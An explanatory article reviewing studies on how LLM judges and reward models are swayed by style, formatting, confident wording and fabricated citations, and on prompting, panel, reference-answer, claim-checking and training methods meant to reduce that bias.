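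Applying the correction to each verdict would help only in close cases. Suppose a judge is 82% sure that the false answer is better, a log-odds of about 1.5. Subtracting 0.40 for the answer's formatting leaves 1.1, so the judge is still 75% sure of the wrong answer. The correction could also overturn a narrow verdict in favor of a correct, polished answer.

A reward model has to separate style from quality in every answer it scores. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, used Arena votes to build a set of answer pairs in which style favors the less preferred answer. Five reward models chose the preferred answer between 20.3% and 50.7% of the time. Low scores are expected on pairs selected this way, but a reward model used in training would give the chatbot the wrong signal on each pair it got wrong, even if the leaderboard were accurate.

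## Does telling a judge to ignore style help?

To correct an individual verdict, a developer has to change how the judge reaches it, and the prompt is the easiest place to start. A general request for fairness isn't enough. The standard prompt in the experiment by Yin and colleagues told judges to focus on factual correctness and avoid any potential bias, but Claude Opus 4.6 still chose 106 wrong answers out of 500 when those answers had fabricated citations.

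Yin and colleagues tried two stronger measures. Bias-aware prompting warns the judge about the bias, naming and describing it, before showing the answers. In self-debiasing, the judge gives a verdict, examines it for signs of the bias, then decides again with that analysis in view. For comparison, they also replaced the judge's own analysis with one from RBD-8B, a small model that other researchers had trained to detect four different biases.

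Llama-3.3-70B prepared the test pairs by rewriting the correct and wrong answers in opposite styles. In one maths question, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. The correct total, 490, is in plain text, while the wrong one, 290, has headings, typeset equations and a box around the result. In the confidence pairs, the wrong answers sound certain and the correct ones are supposed to be hedged, although the published example of a correct answer is not. The table gives the percentage of 500 pairs in which each judge chose the correct answer.

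| Judge | Style of the wrong answer | Standard prompt | Warning | RBD-8B as critic | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fabricated citations | 78.8 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Confident wording | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Formatting | 97.6 | 96.8 | 95.0 | 98.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Fabricated citations | 71.2 | 82.8 | 77.6 | 82.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Confident wording | 92.4 | 96.0 | 91.4 | 96.2 |
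| gpt-oss-120b | Formatting | 95.2 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 97.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Fabricated citations | 51.0 | 74.8 | 61.8 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Confident wording | 92.8 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 96.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Formatting | 91.2 | 90.8 | 88.6 | 95.6 |

Confident wording and formatting caused few errors even without a warning, so there was little to correct. The formatting warning made all three judges slightly less accurate, by two to four verdicts each. The citation warning raised accuracy by about 12 points for Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b and by 24 points for Gemma, which had been no more accurate than chance without it.

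These gains may overstate how well the warning works. The warning tells the judge that fake citations and academic jargon don't make an answer more correct, and that an answer may sound unsure and still be right. In these pairs, the wrong answer always has the impressive style, so a judge that responded to the warning by always picking the plainer answer would score 100% without checking any facts. A stricter test would add genuine citations to the correct answer in half the pairs.

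Yin and colleagues also don't report how the judges did on the same pairs before Llama rewrote them. The citation questions come from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, so the judges may have made some of the 106 errors even without the citations.

### Why self-criticism fixed fewer errors

The warning corrected 62 of Opus 4.6's 106 citation errors but, going by the totals, made three correct verdicts wrong. Self-criticism corrected 28 errors and made no correct verdicts wrong, so its weakness was that it changed too few verdicts. For gpt-oss-120b, the two methods worked almost equally well.

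One case shows how the criticism fails. The question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism in the *Lancet* confirmed. The correct answer, which was hedged, was that there is no link between the vaccine and autism. The wrong answer was that Wakefield documented a link in a 1998 *Lancet* paper. When Opus 4.6 reviewed its choice of the wrong answer, it wrote that the research was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing, but still called the choice unbiased on the grounds that the wrong answer addressed the question more directly.

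The critic's instructions explain much of this. The critic has to decide whether the earlier verdict was biased without seeing the reasoning behind it, so it can nearly always find an innocent explanation, such as relevance. It must also report bias only when there is clear, specific evidence and answer "No" in ambiguous cases. The judge then makes its final decision after reading an analysis that finds no bias in its first choice. The warning avoids these problems by telling the judge, before it chooses an answer, how to treat a citation. A critic that had to assess whether the chosen answer was true might do better, but the experiment didn't include one.

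(The Wakefield case is an awkward example of a fabricated citation, since the paper existed and did claim a link. Its correct answer also hedges, so the citation may not be the only thing that put the judge off.)

When the prompt attributed the verdict to a different model, Opus 4.6's final accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points on any of seven biases, so a tendency to favor its own verdict doesn't seem to be the problem.

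For some biases, a self-critique prompt works better when it names the bias, although Yin and colleagues conclude that a general prompt is nearly as effective. Asking Opus 4.6 about "any systematic bias" raised its accuracy on citations from 78.8% to 80.8%, compared with 84.4% when the prompt named authority bias. On pairs with a long wrong answer, the general prompt raised accuracy from 94.0% to 94.8%, and the specific one raised it to 98.6%. A prompt that described all seven biases without saying which applied did almost as well as the specific one, so a developer who doesn't know which bias to expect can list the likely ones.

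### When the judge stops choosing

A judge told to ignore citations may also ignore differences that matter. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested this in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* by giving GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash five prompts of increasing strictness. The mildest asked only which answer was better, and the strictest pushed the judge towards ties.

Under the mildest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations in 85.8% of pairs whose content was otherwise the same. Claude did so in 50.9% and DeepSeek in 47.2%. Source labels had more effect than extra length or quoted evidence. Stricter prompts suppressed this tie-break preference, and all three judges still picked the right answer at least 93.0% of the time when only one was correct. In some of those pairs the correct answer had the citations, which makes it less likely that a warning just teaches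 judges to reject any answer with citations.

As the prompts to ignore style became stricter, judges began to call some pairs ties even though one of the two correct answers was better supported. This started before the strictest prompt. Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born. One answer names the director and then the birthplace, while the other gives only the birthplace but has source labels. In 100 pairs with roughly this kind of gap, two annotators both preferred the complete, plain answer 91 times.

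A tie is the correct verdict on these pairs if only the final answer matters, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which system explains its answers better.

The paper's headline result is that the win rate of the worse answer with citations fell from as much as 50.5% to 0%, but the 50.5% is GPT-5.5's rate on a separate set in which the plain answer was only slightly more specific. Both annotators rated the plain answer better in only one of those 100 pairs, so GPT-5.5 made few clear mistakes on that set.

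Zhao and colleagues found that splitting the work into two calls largely avoided the unwanted ties. The first call rewrites each answer as a record without citations, keeping its conclusion and noting any missing or unsupported steps. The second compares the records. With this method, judges chose the better-supported plain answer 96.5% to 100% of the time. But the records list exactly the kind of defect the researchers had put into the answers, so the method may do less well on faults nobody planned for.

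### Better agreement with the same taste

Many tests of a new grading procedure measure only whether the judge agrees with people more often. *Judging the Judges* shows why this is a poor substitute for measuring bias. Besides the baseline prompt, Soumik tried several procedures on 400 pairs from MT-Bench:

- judging each pair in both orders and calling a tie when the verdicts differ;
- scoring five criteria, including accuracy and clarity, before the verdict;
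- reasoning step by step before the verdict;
- combining all three.

He also remeasured the preference for Markdown after several of these changes. Judging in both orders changed the preference by no more than 0.06. The table gives the results of reasoning and of the combined procedure for two of his five judges, both from 2025. LLMBar is a set of pairs of answers in which one is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. The last two columns use the same scale as his earlier scores, where 0 means no preference.

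| Judge and procedure | Agreement, MT-Bench (%) | Agreement, LLMBar (%) | Markdown preference | Length preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, baseline | 58.0 | 74.0 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 65.2 | 87.0 | +0.49 | +0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, combined | 69.5 | 78.0 | +0.73 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, baseline | 66.0 | 83.5 | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 66.2 | 83.5 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
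| Gemini 2.5 Pro, combined | 65.5 | 76.5 | +0.74 | +0.32 |

The combined procedure brought Claude's verdicts much closer to people's but slightly increased its preference for Markdown. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning weakened the preference for Markdown but did not change agreement with people. In both cases, looking only at agreement would have led to the wrong conclusion about style.

Agreement can rise for reasons unrelated to style, such as a change in how often a judge calls a tie. People called a tie on 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs. Most judges called far fewer, so a procedure that turns inconsistent verdicts into ties can bring a judge's tie rate closer to people's. The combined procedure raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's ties from 17 to 65 and its agreement from 63.5% to 71.0%, the best result in the study. On LLMBar, where a tie is always wrong, the combined procedure lowered Llama 3.3-70B's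 agreement from 66.5% to 53.5%.

Claude's 13-point gain on LLMBar from reasoning is better evidence of resistance to style, because a judge has to reject worse answers that look attractive to do well on that test. The other judges gained four points or less. Reasoning also moved four of the five judges towards longer answers, and GPT-4o's length score went from −0.04 to +0.26. The length scores are less reliable than the others because in 16 pairs the "expanded" answer was the shorter one.

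The rubric alone changed agreement on MT-Bench by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

### Reasoning before or after the verdict

Two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning protects a judge from bias. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen3 models with and without "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Thinking raised the 4B model's accuracy by about 10 points with less than twice the computation.

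Letting the judge think also made its verdicts more stable. When another model padded the worse answer, the judge kept its original verdict 73.9% of the time without thinking and 83.5% with it. Part of this gain came from verdicts being more stable in general. When an irrelevant sentence in one answer described its author volunteering at an animal shelter, the judge kept its verdict 89.2% of the time without thinking and 93.8% with it. Jayarao and colleagues didn't test confident wording or formatting.

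*Faithful or Fabricated?*, from May 2026, tested confident wording and got a less encouraging result. Five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters compared summaries of the same document before and after the researchers made one sound more assertive without changing its facts. The share of verdicts favouring that summary rose by 4 to 11 percentage points when the prompt simply asked for a verdict, and by 8 to 14 when it told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The judges' explanations also changed more with the second prompt, often praising the assertive summary in terms that matched its tone. The paper calls this rationalisation, meaning an explanation that justifies a preference without revealing its cause.

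The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they tested different things. The paper describes its criteria prompt as structured chain-of-thought, but the published prompt has the judge give its verdict first and a short explanation afterwards, so any reasoning it writes comes too late to affect the choice. The prompt also includes fluency as one of four criteria, which tells the judge to reward good style. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using such a rubric than against having the judge reason before it decides.

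In a third procedure from the same paper, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, and then scores the summaries from the notes alone. With this procedure, an assertive tone moved verdicts by at most 2 points. The judges correctly called a tie on 82% to 94% of pairs with equivalent content, but the experiment doesn't show whether they can still distinguish summaries that differ moderately in quality. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and its judges are much smaller models than the ones companies usually rely on.

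A rubric works best when it supplies a rule that the judge wouldn't otherwise apply. Jayarao and colleagues found that a detailed rubric explaining what counts as a proper refusal raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy on safety questions from 84.2% to 95.3%. The model reached only 87.7% by thinking. On reasoning questions, where the judge has to work out which answer is correct, the rubric added only 1.5 points, while thinking added 19.

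### Do more judges help?

Majority voting by a panel of judges cancels errors that the members make independently, such as those from one model's peculiar tastes, but it doesn't remove a bias they share. Suppose that each judge picks the more polished of two equally good answers 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three picks it 78% of the time, and a majority of nine 90%. The panel is more consistent than its members, but also more biased. The bias would cancel out only if the members had opposite preferences.

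Judges also tend to go wrong on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, $\bar{\phi}$, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

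With $k = 9$ judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise it above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

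The panel still beat its members' average accuracy of about 67.5%, so voting is useful to someone who doesn't know which judge is best. But on Kohli's other two sets of sentences, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

Asking one model repeatedly is worse still. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, repeated votes from the same Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so nine votes give barely more information than one. Mixing model families under a shared prompt didn't make the errors independent either.

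Judges with different designs can make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They took its 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of human-rated texts, including essays and dialogues, and had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grade the same 84 items. The three models gave the same wrong rating as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For a second model of this type, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. No jury of several judges was reliably more accurate than the best single judge.

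Some of these shared errors may be reasonable opinions. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on ones where the raters disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't vary the style of the texts, so they can't tell whether a shared bias toward polished writing caused the errors. Their results still show that agreement between different models is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

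Agreement among judges can also make a comparison between two chatbots misleading. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) calculated that ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Dependence was strongest among accurate frontier models. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors. They recommend checking a panel against a small set of examples with trusted answers before relying on its votes.

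## Do reference answers and fact checks keep style out of the grade?

A developer who has trusted answers can also give them to the judge as references, so it doesn't have to rely on its own knowledge. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) studied how much this changes the verdicts in three languages. Their calibration experiments test what the judge knows about the task it grades, and their sensitivity experiments vary whether and where the reference answer appears in the prompt.

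Without a reference, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding a reference flipped their verdicts "by as much as 85%" in some settings, and human graders who checked a subset generally agreed with the changes. The 85% is the largest effect, so it doesn't show what is typical. But if most of the flips in the 85% setting were corrections, the judge there had been wrong more often than right.

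*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) suggests that the ratings of 12 judge models may have bunched near the top of the scale because most answers look good on their own. According to *No Free Labels* (2025), judges without a reference agree with experts only on questions they can answer themselves. Judges can be lenient in other tasks as well. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 judges checking feedback on buggy programs often accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

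A judge's generosity is only indirectly connected to fluency bias, since a generous judge may accept clumsy wrong answers as readily as fluent ones. A reference makes errors easier to detect, so style should determine fewer verdicts even if the judge favours polished text as much as before. GPT-4o-mini's rare reversals are an example. Style could still affect a verdict when the comparison with the reference is unclear, as may have happened in EMBER.

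A small judge also makes mistakes when it has the answer key. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Qwen3-14B graded 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells. It couldn't reliably tell right from wrong without the key. With the key, it accepted 10.3% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.6% of the correct ones. Only 20.4% of the answers were correct, so false acceptances outnumbered false rejections by more than two to one, and the systems' measured accuracy was 25.2%.

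### When the judge disagrees with the key

Some judges overrule the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on EMBER, tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by giving judges deliberately wrong references. Each test item has a question, two references and a candidate answer to match each reference.

One question is about a goalkeeper, and its original reference answer is Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaces him with another person from the same dataset, Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A plausible swap replaces him with a believable wrong answer from GPT-5, the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. The judge has to grade by the reference, so it should accept "Lehmann" when the reference is Lehmann and reject it when the reference is Buffon. The two references and two answers make four pairings, and the judge should accept only the two that match.

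The table shows percent accuracy with random swaps on two of the four datasets, SciQ (science questions) and PopQA (mostly "who" questions).

| Judge | SciQ, original reference | SciQ, swapped reference | PopQA, original reference | PopQA, swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 99.2 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 98.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 99.5 | 86.5 |
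| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.7 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.7 | 99.3 |

With a swapped reference, a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, so a score near 50% doesn't mean the judge was guessing. A judge that graded purely by its own knowledge would score close to 0%. Lee and colleagues report that the worst failures were rejections of answers that matched the swapped reference, which fits GPT-4o's 49.8%. Llama's 36.2% is too low to come from rejections alone, so Llama must also have accepted at least 27.6% of the answers that the swapped reference contradicted.

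The judges' beliefs seem to be the cause. Accuracy hardly changed when the new reference was the judge's own answer to the question, so the judges could follow the procedure.

Lee and colleagues conclude that all the judges were vulnerable and that larger models did no better, but their results for reasoning models were better. GPT-5, from 2025, lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and thinking cut Qwen-3-30B's loss on SciQ from 49.3 points to 13.8. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step helped less reliably. Its loss on SciQ grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random swaps but shrank from 22.0 to 17.8 with plausible ones. A firmer instruction reduced the loss with random swaps to 34.1 points.

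The test is artificial, as its designers acknowledge. Refusing to accept Joyce John II as a goalkeeper is a sensible reaction to a corrupted reference answer, and a judge that reacts this way might catch real mistakes in a benchmark. The practical danger is that a judge will reject a correct reference answer because it is newer than the judge's knowledge. But on questions about fast-changing facts, the gap was small, probably because the judges held weaker beliefs about them. The experiment didn't vary style, but a judge that disregards the reference answer also loses the protection it gives against being swayed by polished writing.

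### Correct answers missing from the key

A judge that follows the reference answer will also reproduce its gaps. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026), the reference answer to one question listed only one of the two properties named in a recording, so the judge rejected every answer that gave both. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge with official answers to legal questions was stricter than human raters. The judge rejected and the raters accepted 10.8% of GPT-4o's answers, while the reverse happened for only 0.9%.

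Some of the answers it rejected were accurate but less specific than the reference. Whether they deserve credit depends on the grading rules. In an older paper also called *Judging the Judges*, the human graders had instructions to mark "December" wrong if the reference was "December 20".

Strict grading offers some protection against fluency bias, since a judge that accepts few wrong answers will accept few polished wrong answers. But it can also penalise a full, well-explained answer for including details that a terse reference lacks.

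Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how many correct answers references miss. A program that looked for the exact wording of a reference rejected 48 of 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. With only the references, LLM judges can recognise a paraphrase but not a correct answer that nobody listed. They gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 to another 26 answers that the references missed and human annotators found correct. Judges that also had retrieved facts gave these answers 0.65 to 0.78.

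The proposed remedy, FactForm, relies on a reference match, or on outside evidence if there is no match. First, a language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches and condenses the results into a short note. This model gets only the question, so a persuasive answer can't steer the search towards favourable evidence. The judge then fills in a form with five fields: whether the answer takes a definite position, how it relates to the references, whether the note supports it, whether the judge's own knowledge supports it, and whether it contains a material error. A program converts the entries into a score.

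| Entries on the form | Score |
|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 |
| Several candidate answers | 0.25 |
| Matches a reference | 1 |
| No match, and the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Less specific than the reference, and the note doesn't settle it | 0.85 |
| Only part of what the question asks for, and the note doesn't settle it | 0.6 |
| Different from the reference, and the note doesn't settle it | 0.75, 0.5 or 0, if the judge thinks it correct, is unsure, or thinks it wrong |

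A false statement about the very thing the question asks multiplies this score by 0.25. The final score is

$$s = 0.9B + 0.1h$$

where $B$ is the result from the form and $h$ is the judge's overall estimate of the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. An impressive style could raise $h$, but $h$ can change the final score by no more than 0.1. Style could have a larger effect if it influenced an entry on the form. Changing "unsure" to "correct" in the last row, for example, would add 0.225.

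Feng and colleagues compared FactForm with eight other graders on new answers from a public collection. FactForm's average error, with correct and wrong answers weighted equally, was 0.077. The best of the other graders, an LLM judge that saw the references and replied "correct" or "incorrect", had an average error of 0.112. Nearly all of the improvement came from recognising more correct answers. FactForm gave wrong answers an average score of 0.073, compared with 0.027 from the simpler judge, so a developer worried mainly about fluent falsehoods might prefer the simpler judge.

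The form and the note each helped reduce the error, which rose to 0.092 when the judge gave only a probability and to 0.087 when it used the form without the note. FactForm costs about four times as much as the simpler judge, and its advantage in average error disappeared when GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge model. The simpler judge also did better on answers that the collection already marked as correct. These results cover only short factual answers in English, and the experiment didn't compare styles.

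### Checking against a source

A summary can be correct in many different ways, so a single reference is a poor standard for it. The alternative is to show the judge the original document. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of why this matters for fluent text. An assistant was asked to use three passages about building work to state the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It replied that the passages didn't contain the information. A judge that saw only this careful, well-written reply found no error in three separate runs. When the judge could also see the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a range of prices.

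Seeing the source raised three judges' balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795 on a public set of claims with human labels, where 0.5 is chance. The weakest judge with the source did far better than the strongest without it, although the judges' prices differed by a factor of at least ten. On a related test, the judges kept 98% of their ability to find errors when they saw only the most relevant 11% of the source.

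When the judge graded news summaries, adding a reference summary cancelled 82% of the gain in precision that came from the news article. Precision is the share of the judge's complaints that were justified. Perhaps the judge treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. Kumar and colleagues, of the company Hosho, set numerical targets before their experiments. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met those targets, so their measurements are more useful than the theory behind them.

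### Counting claims

Claim-by-claim checking compares an answer with a source or reference in a more systematic way. A language model splits the answer into claims, each of which is a single statement that can be true or false. A second step checks whether the source supports each claim, and a program counts the results. RAGAS, a widely used set of tools for this purpose, splits the reference answer into claims too, and calculates

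$$P = \frac{\text{supported claims in the answer}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{reference claims found in the answer}}{\text{all reference claims}}$$

$P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. Their combination is $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$.

Suppose someone asks when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon and what each astronaut did. The reference answer contains four claims: Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, Armstrong walked on the Moon, Aldrin walked on the Moon, and Collins stayed in orbit. Suppose also that two answers have the same content but different styles.

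| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | It landed in July 1969. I think Armstrong and Collins walked on the Moon. |
| Polished | A bold heading, "One Giant Leap", and then: In July 1969, Apollo 11 landed on the Moon. Undoubtedly, Neil Armstrong and Michael Collins walked on its surface. |

Each answer makes three claims. The reference supports the claims about the date and Armstrong's walk but contradicts the one about Collins's walk, so precision is 2/3. The answers cover two of the four reference claims, so recall is 1/2 and $F_1$ is 0.57. The heading and the word "undoubtedly" add no claims about the mission, so if the splitter ignores them, the polished answer scores no higher than the other.

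Both answers omit Aldrin, but this doesn't lower their precision. An answer that gave only the date would have perfect precision despite omitting all three astronauts. Its recall would be only 1/4, but measuring recall requires someone to decide what a complete answer should include. If the reference were a long article, recall would penalise every concise answer.

Padding can raise precision. If the source is a whole article about the mission, adding four true but irrelevant statements from it would raise precision from 2/3 to 6/7, even though the answer still named the wrong astronaut. Each claim also counts equally, so an error about a detail lowers precision as much as an error about the main point.

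The method may also discard useful information. The "I think" in the plain answer signals doubt about the false claim, so that answer should score higher than the polished one under the ranking Fein and colleagues proposed. A splitter that drops the hedge treats the two answers the same. The splitting can also vary. If the model keeps "Neil Armstrong and Michael Collins walked on its surface" as one claim, precision falls to 1/2. If presentation changed where the splitter divides a sentence, it would again affect the grade.

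### How well does counting find errors?

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) compared claim counts with ordinary LLM judges by planting errors in answers. It used 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a paragraph-long answer. A language model paraphrased each answer and then corrupted it in four steps, adding more false details each time while keeping the text fluent. A good grader should lower its score at every step.

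Kendall's tau measures how consistently the score falls as errors increase. It is −1 if the score always falls and 0 if the score and the errors are unrelated. Every method had the reference answer.

| Method | Language model | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Prometheus-v2 7B | −0.70 |
| LLM judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.86 |
| Claims checked by a small specialised model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.94 |
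| RAGAS claim check | GPT-4o-mini | −0.95 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of −0.86 means about 93% of pairs are in the right order, and −0.94 means about 97% are. The two Llama rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same model, in one case to grade the whole answer and in the other only to split it into claims. The language models are old, and the experiments come unchanged from a 2025 workshop paper.

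The test favours methods that count errors, because each step adds more of them. One question is who the United States won its independence from. The first three corrupted versions get dates and other details wrong but still mention British rule, and only the fourth changes it to Spanish rule. A judge that graded mainly on the answer to that question would have reason to score the first three almost alike, and this measure would mark it down for that.

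Gharsallah and colleagues also didn't test changes that leave the facts alone, which a test of fluency bias requires. They cite work by Ramprasad and Wallace in which adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" raised the scores that specialised checking models gave, while prompted language models were less affected. Rewording can also cause problems. The checker that Kumar and colleagues built from a small model found about as many errors as an LLM judge in answers close to their source (92.7% against 91.5%), with a quarter fewer false alarms. But on summaries, which paraphrase their source, its balanced accuracy was 0.522, barely above chance. Such a checker could be unaffected by a confident tone and still depend heavily on wording.

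### Two scores instead of one

Claim counts don't measure how clear the writing is, so a developer who values clarity needs a second score. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* uses a prompt that tells the judge to grade only fluency and ignore false claims. This suits the paper's purpose, which is to make chatbots' prose sound less like a chatbot's without making it incoherent. Its test material also includes fiction and opinion pieces, where accuracy often doesn't matter. A prompt for grading correctness would need to tell the judge to ignore how well the answer reads.

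Instructions like these don't guarantee that the scores are independent. In the speech study, telling Qwen3-8B not to reward verbose answers lowered its agreement with human grading from 92% to 89%, a drop of about three answers out of 93, because the model began to treat length as a sign of correctness.

There is little direct evidence that polish affects a separate correctness score. The Collective Intelligence Project's example of a shifting clarity score shows only that scores can affect each other within one prompt. Feuer and colleagues found high correlations between criteria, but these could arise either because one score influences another or because good answers are good in several ways. A proper test would change only the style of an answer and record the correctness score, then change only the facts and record the fluency score. Running the test with one call for both scores, and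 again with a separate call for each, would show whether separate calls help.

Style can still affect the grade if the developer averages separate scores for correctness and fluency, even if the two scores are perfectly independent. Suppose a plain correct answer gets 8 for correctness and 4 for fluency, while a polished wrong one gets 4 and 9. The averages are 6 and 6.5, so the wrong answer wins. The correct answer wins if the developer compares correctness first and uses fluency only when the two answers are about equally correct.

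## Can reward models be trained to ignore style?

A reward model takes no grading instructions, so a developer can't tell it to put correctness before fluency. The remaining options are to change the pairs it learns from, change what its training optimises, or correct the model after training.

### Wrong answers with the better style

If a reward model has learned that polished answers are usually better, training it on pairs in which the polished answer is wrong should weaken that association. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) made 8,504 such pairs for *OffsetBias* and added them to 268,000 existing preferences. They first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that displayed a particular bias, but had trouble getting answers of suitable difficulty. Asking for a particular mistake worked better. For 5,442 pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a fault such as a false fact or a missing part.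 For the other 3,062, GPT-4 changed the question slightly and wrote a detailed answer to the changed version.

Park and colleagues then removed pairs that two existing judges both got right. This kept the difficult pairs, but it may also have kept mislabelled ones, since a good judge will seem to fail on a pair whose supposedly wrong answer is acceptable. They used GPT-4 to screen for such answers.

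The new pairs improved a Llama-3-8B judge in every category of three benchmarks. But in the experiment on lists and emojis, the reward model trained with these pairs preferred lists more strongly than before.

Zhou and colleagues targeted specific biases. They had GPT-4o write additional wrong answers to the questions in ordinary preference pairs. Each new answer was meant to contain a cue from the list JudgeBiasBench is based on. For example, when a user asks what 2 plus 2 is "but spooky", the new wrong answer is "undoubtedly 666". Two annotators checked 100 finished examples. They thought the preferred answer was still better in 96, but found the intended cue in only 87.

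During training, the reward model compares the preferred answer with all the wrong ones at once. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + e^{s^-/\tau} + \sum_i e^{\tilde{s}_i/\tau}}$$

where $s^+$ is the score of the preferred answer, $s^-$ the score of the original rejected answer, and $\tilde{s}_i$ the scores of the new wrong answers. The constant $\tau$ is 0.5. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2, the rejected one 0 and a polished wrong one 1.5. Without the polished answer the loss is only 0.02, so the model has little to learn from the pair. With it the loss is 0.33, and training lowers the polished answer's score.

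LLM judges need a different procedure because they write their verdicts. They first learn to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples of each bias, then undergo reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts. The table gives accuracy in percent and JudgeBiasBench's bias sensitivity rate (lower is better).

| Model and training | Original pairs | Pairs with cues | Sensitivity rate | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
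|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B judge, ordinary | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 80.4 | 53.4 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge, OffsetBias | 74.8 | 66.9 | 20.5 | 77.4 | 51.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge, bias-aware | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 79.7 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B reward model, ordinary | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 | 89.9 | 60.9 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B reward model, OffsetBias | 77.4 | 60.9 | 29.6 | 89.3 | 61.4 | 69.6 |
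| Qwen2.5-7B reward model, bias-aware | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 90.6 | 58.3 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model, ordinary | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 | 89.4 | 60.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model, bias-aware | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 | 89.9 | 56.6 | 70.1 |

Bias-aware training may have taught the models to penalize stylistic cues instead of ignoring them. All three models trained this way were more accurate on the pairs with cues than on the originals, whereas a model that ignored the cues should do about equally well on both. Measured in log-odds, the cues lowered the ordinary Qwen reward model's accuracy by 0.93 and raised the bias-aware one's by 0.29. This is probably because GPT-4o added stylistic cues only to wrong answers in the training data, and the cues appear in the worse answer in the test too. The sensitivity rate can't detect a bias against the cues because it counts only verdicts that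 change from right to wrong.

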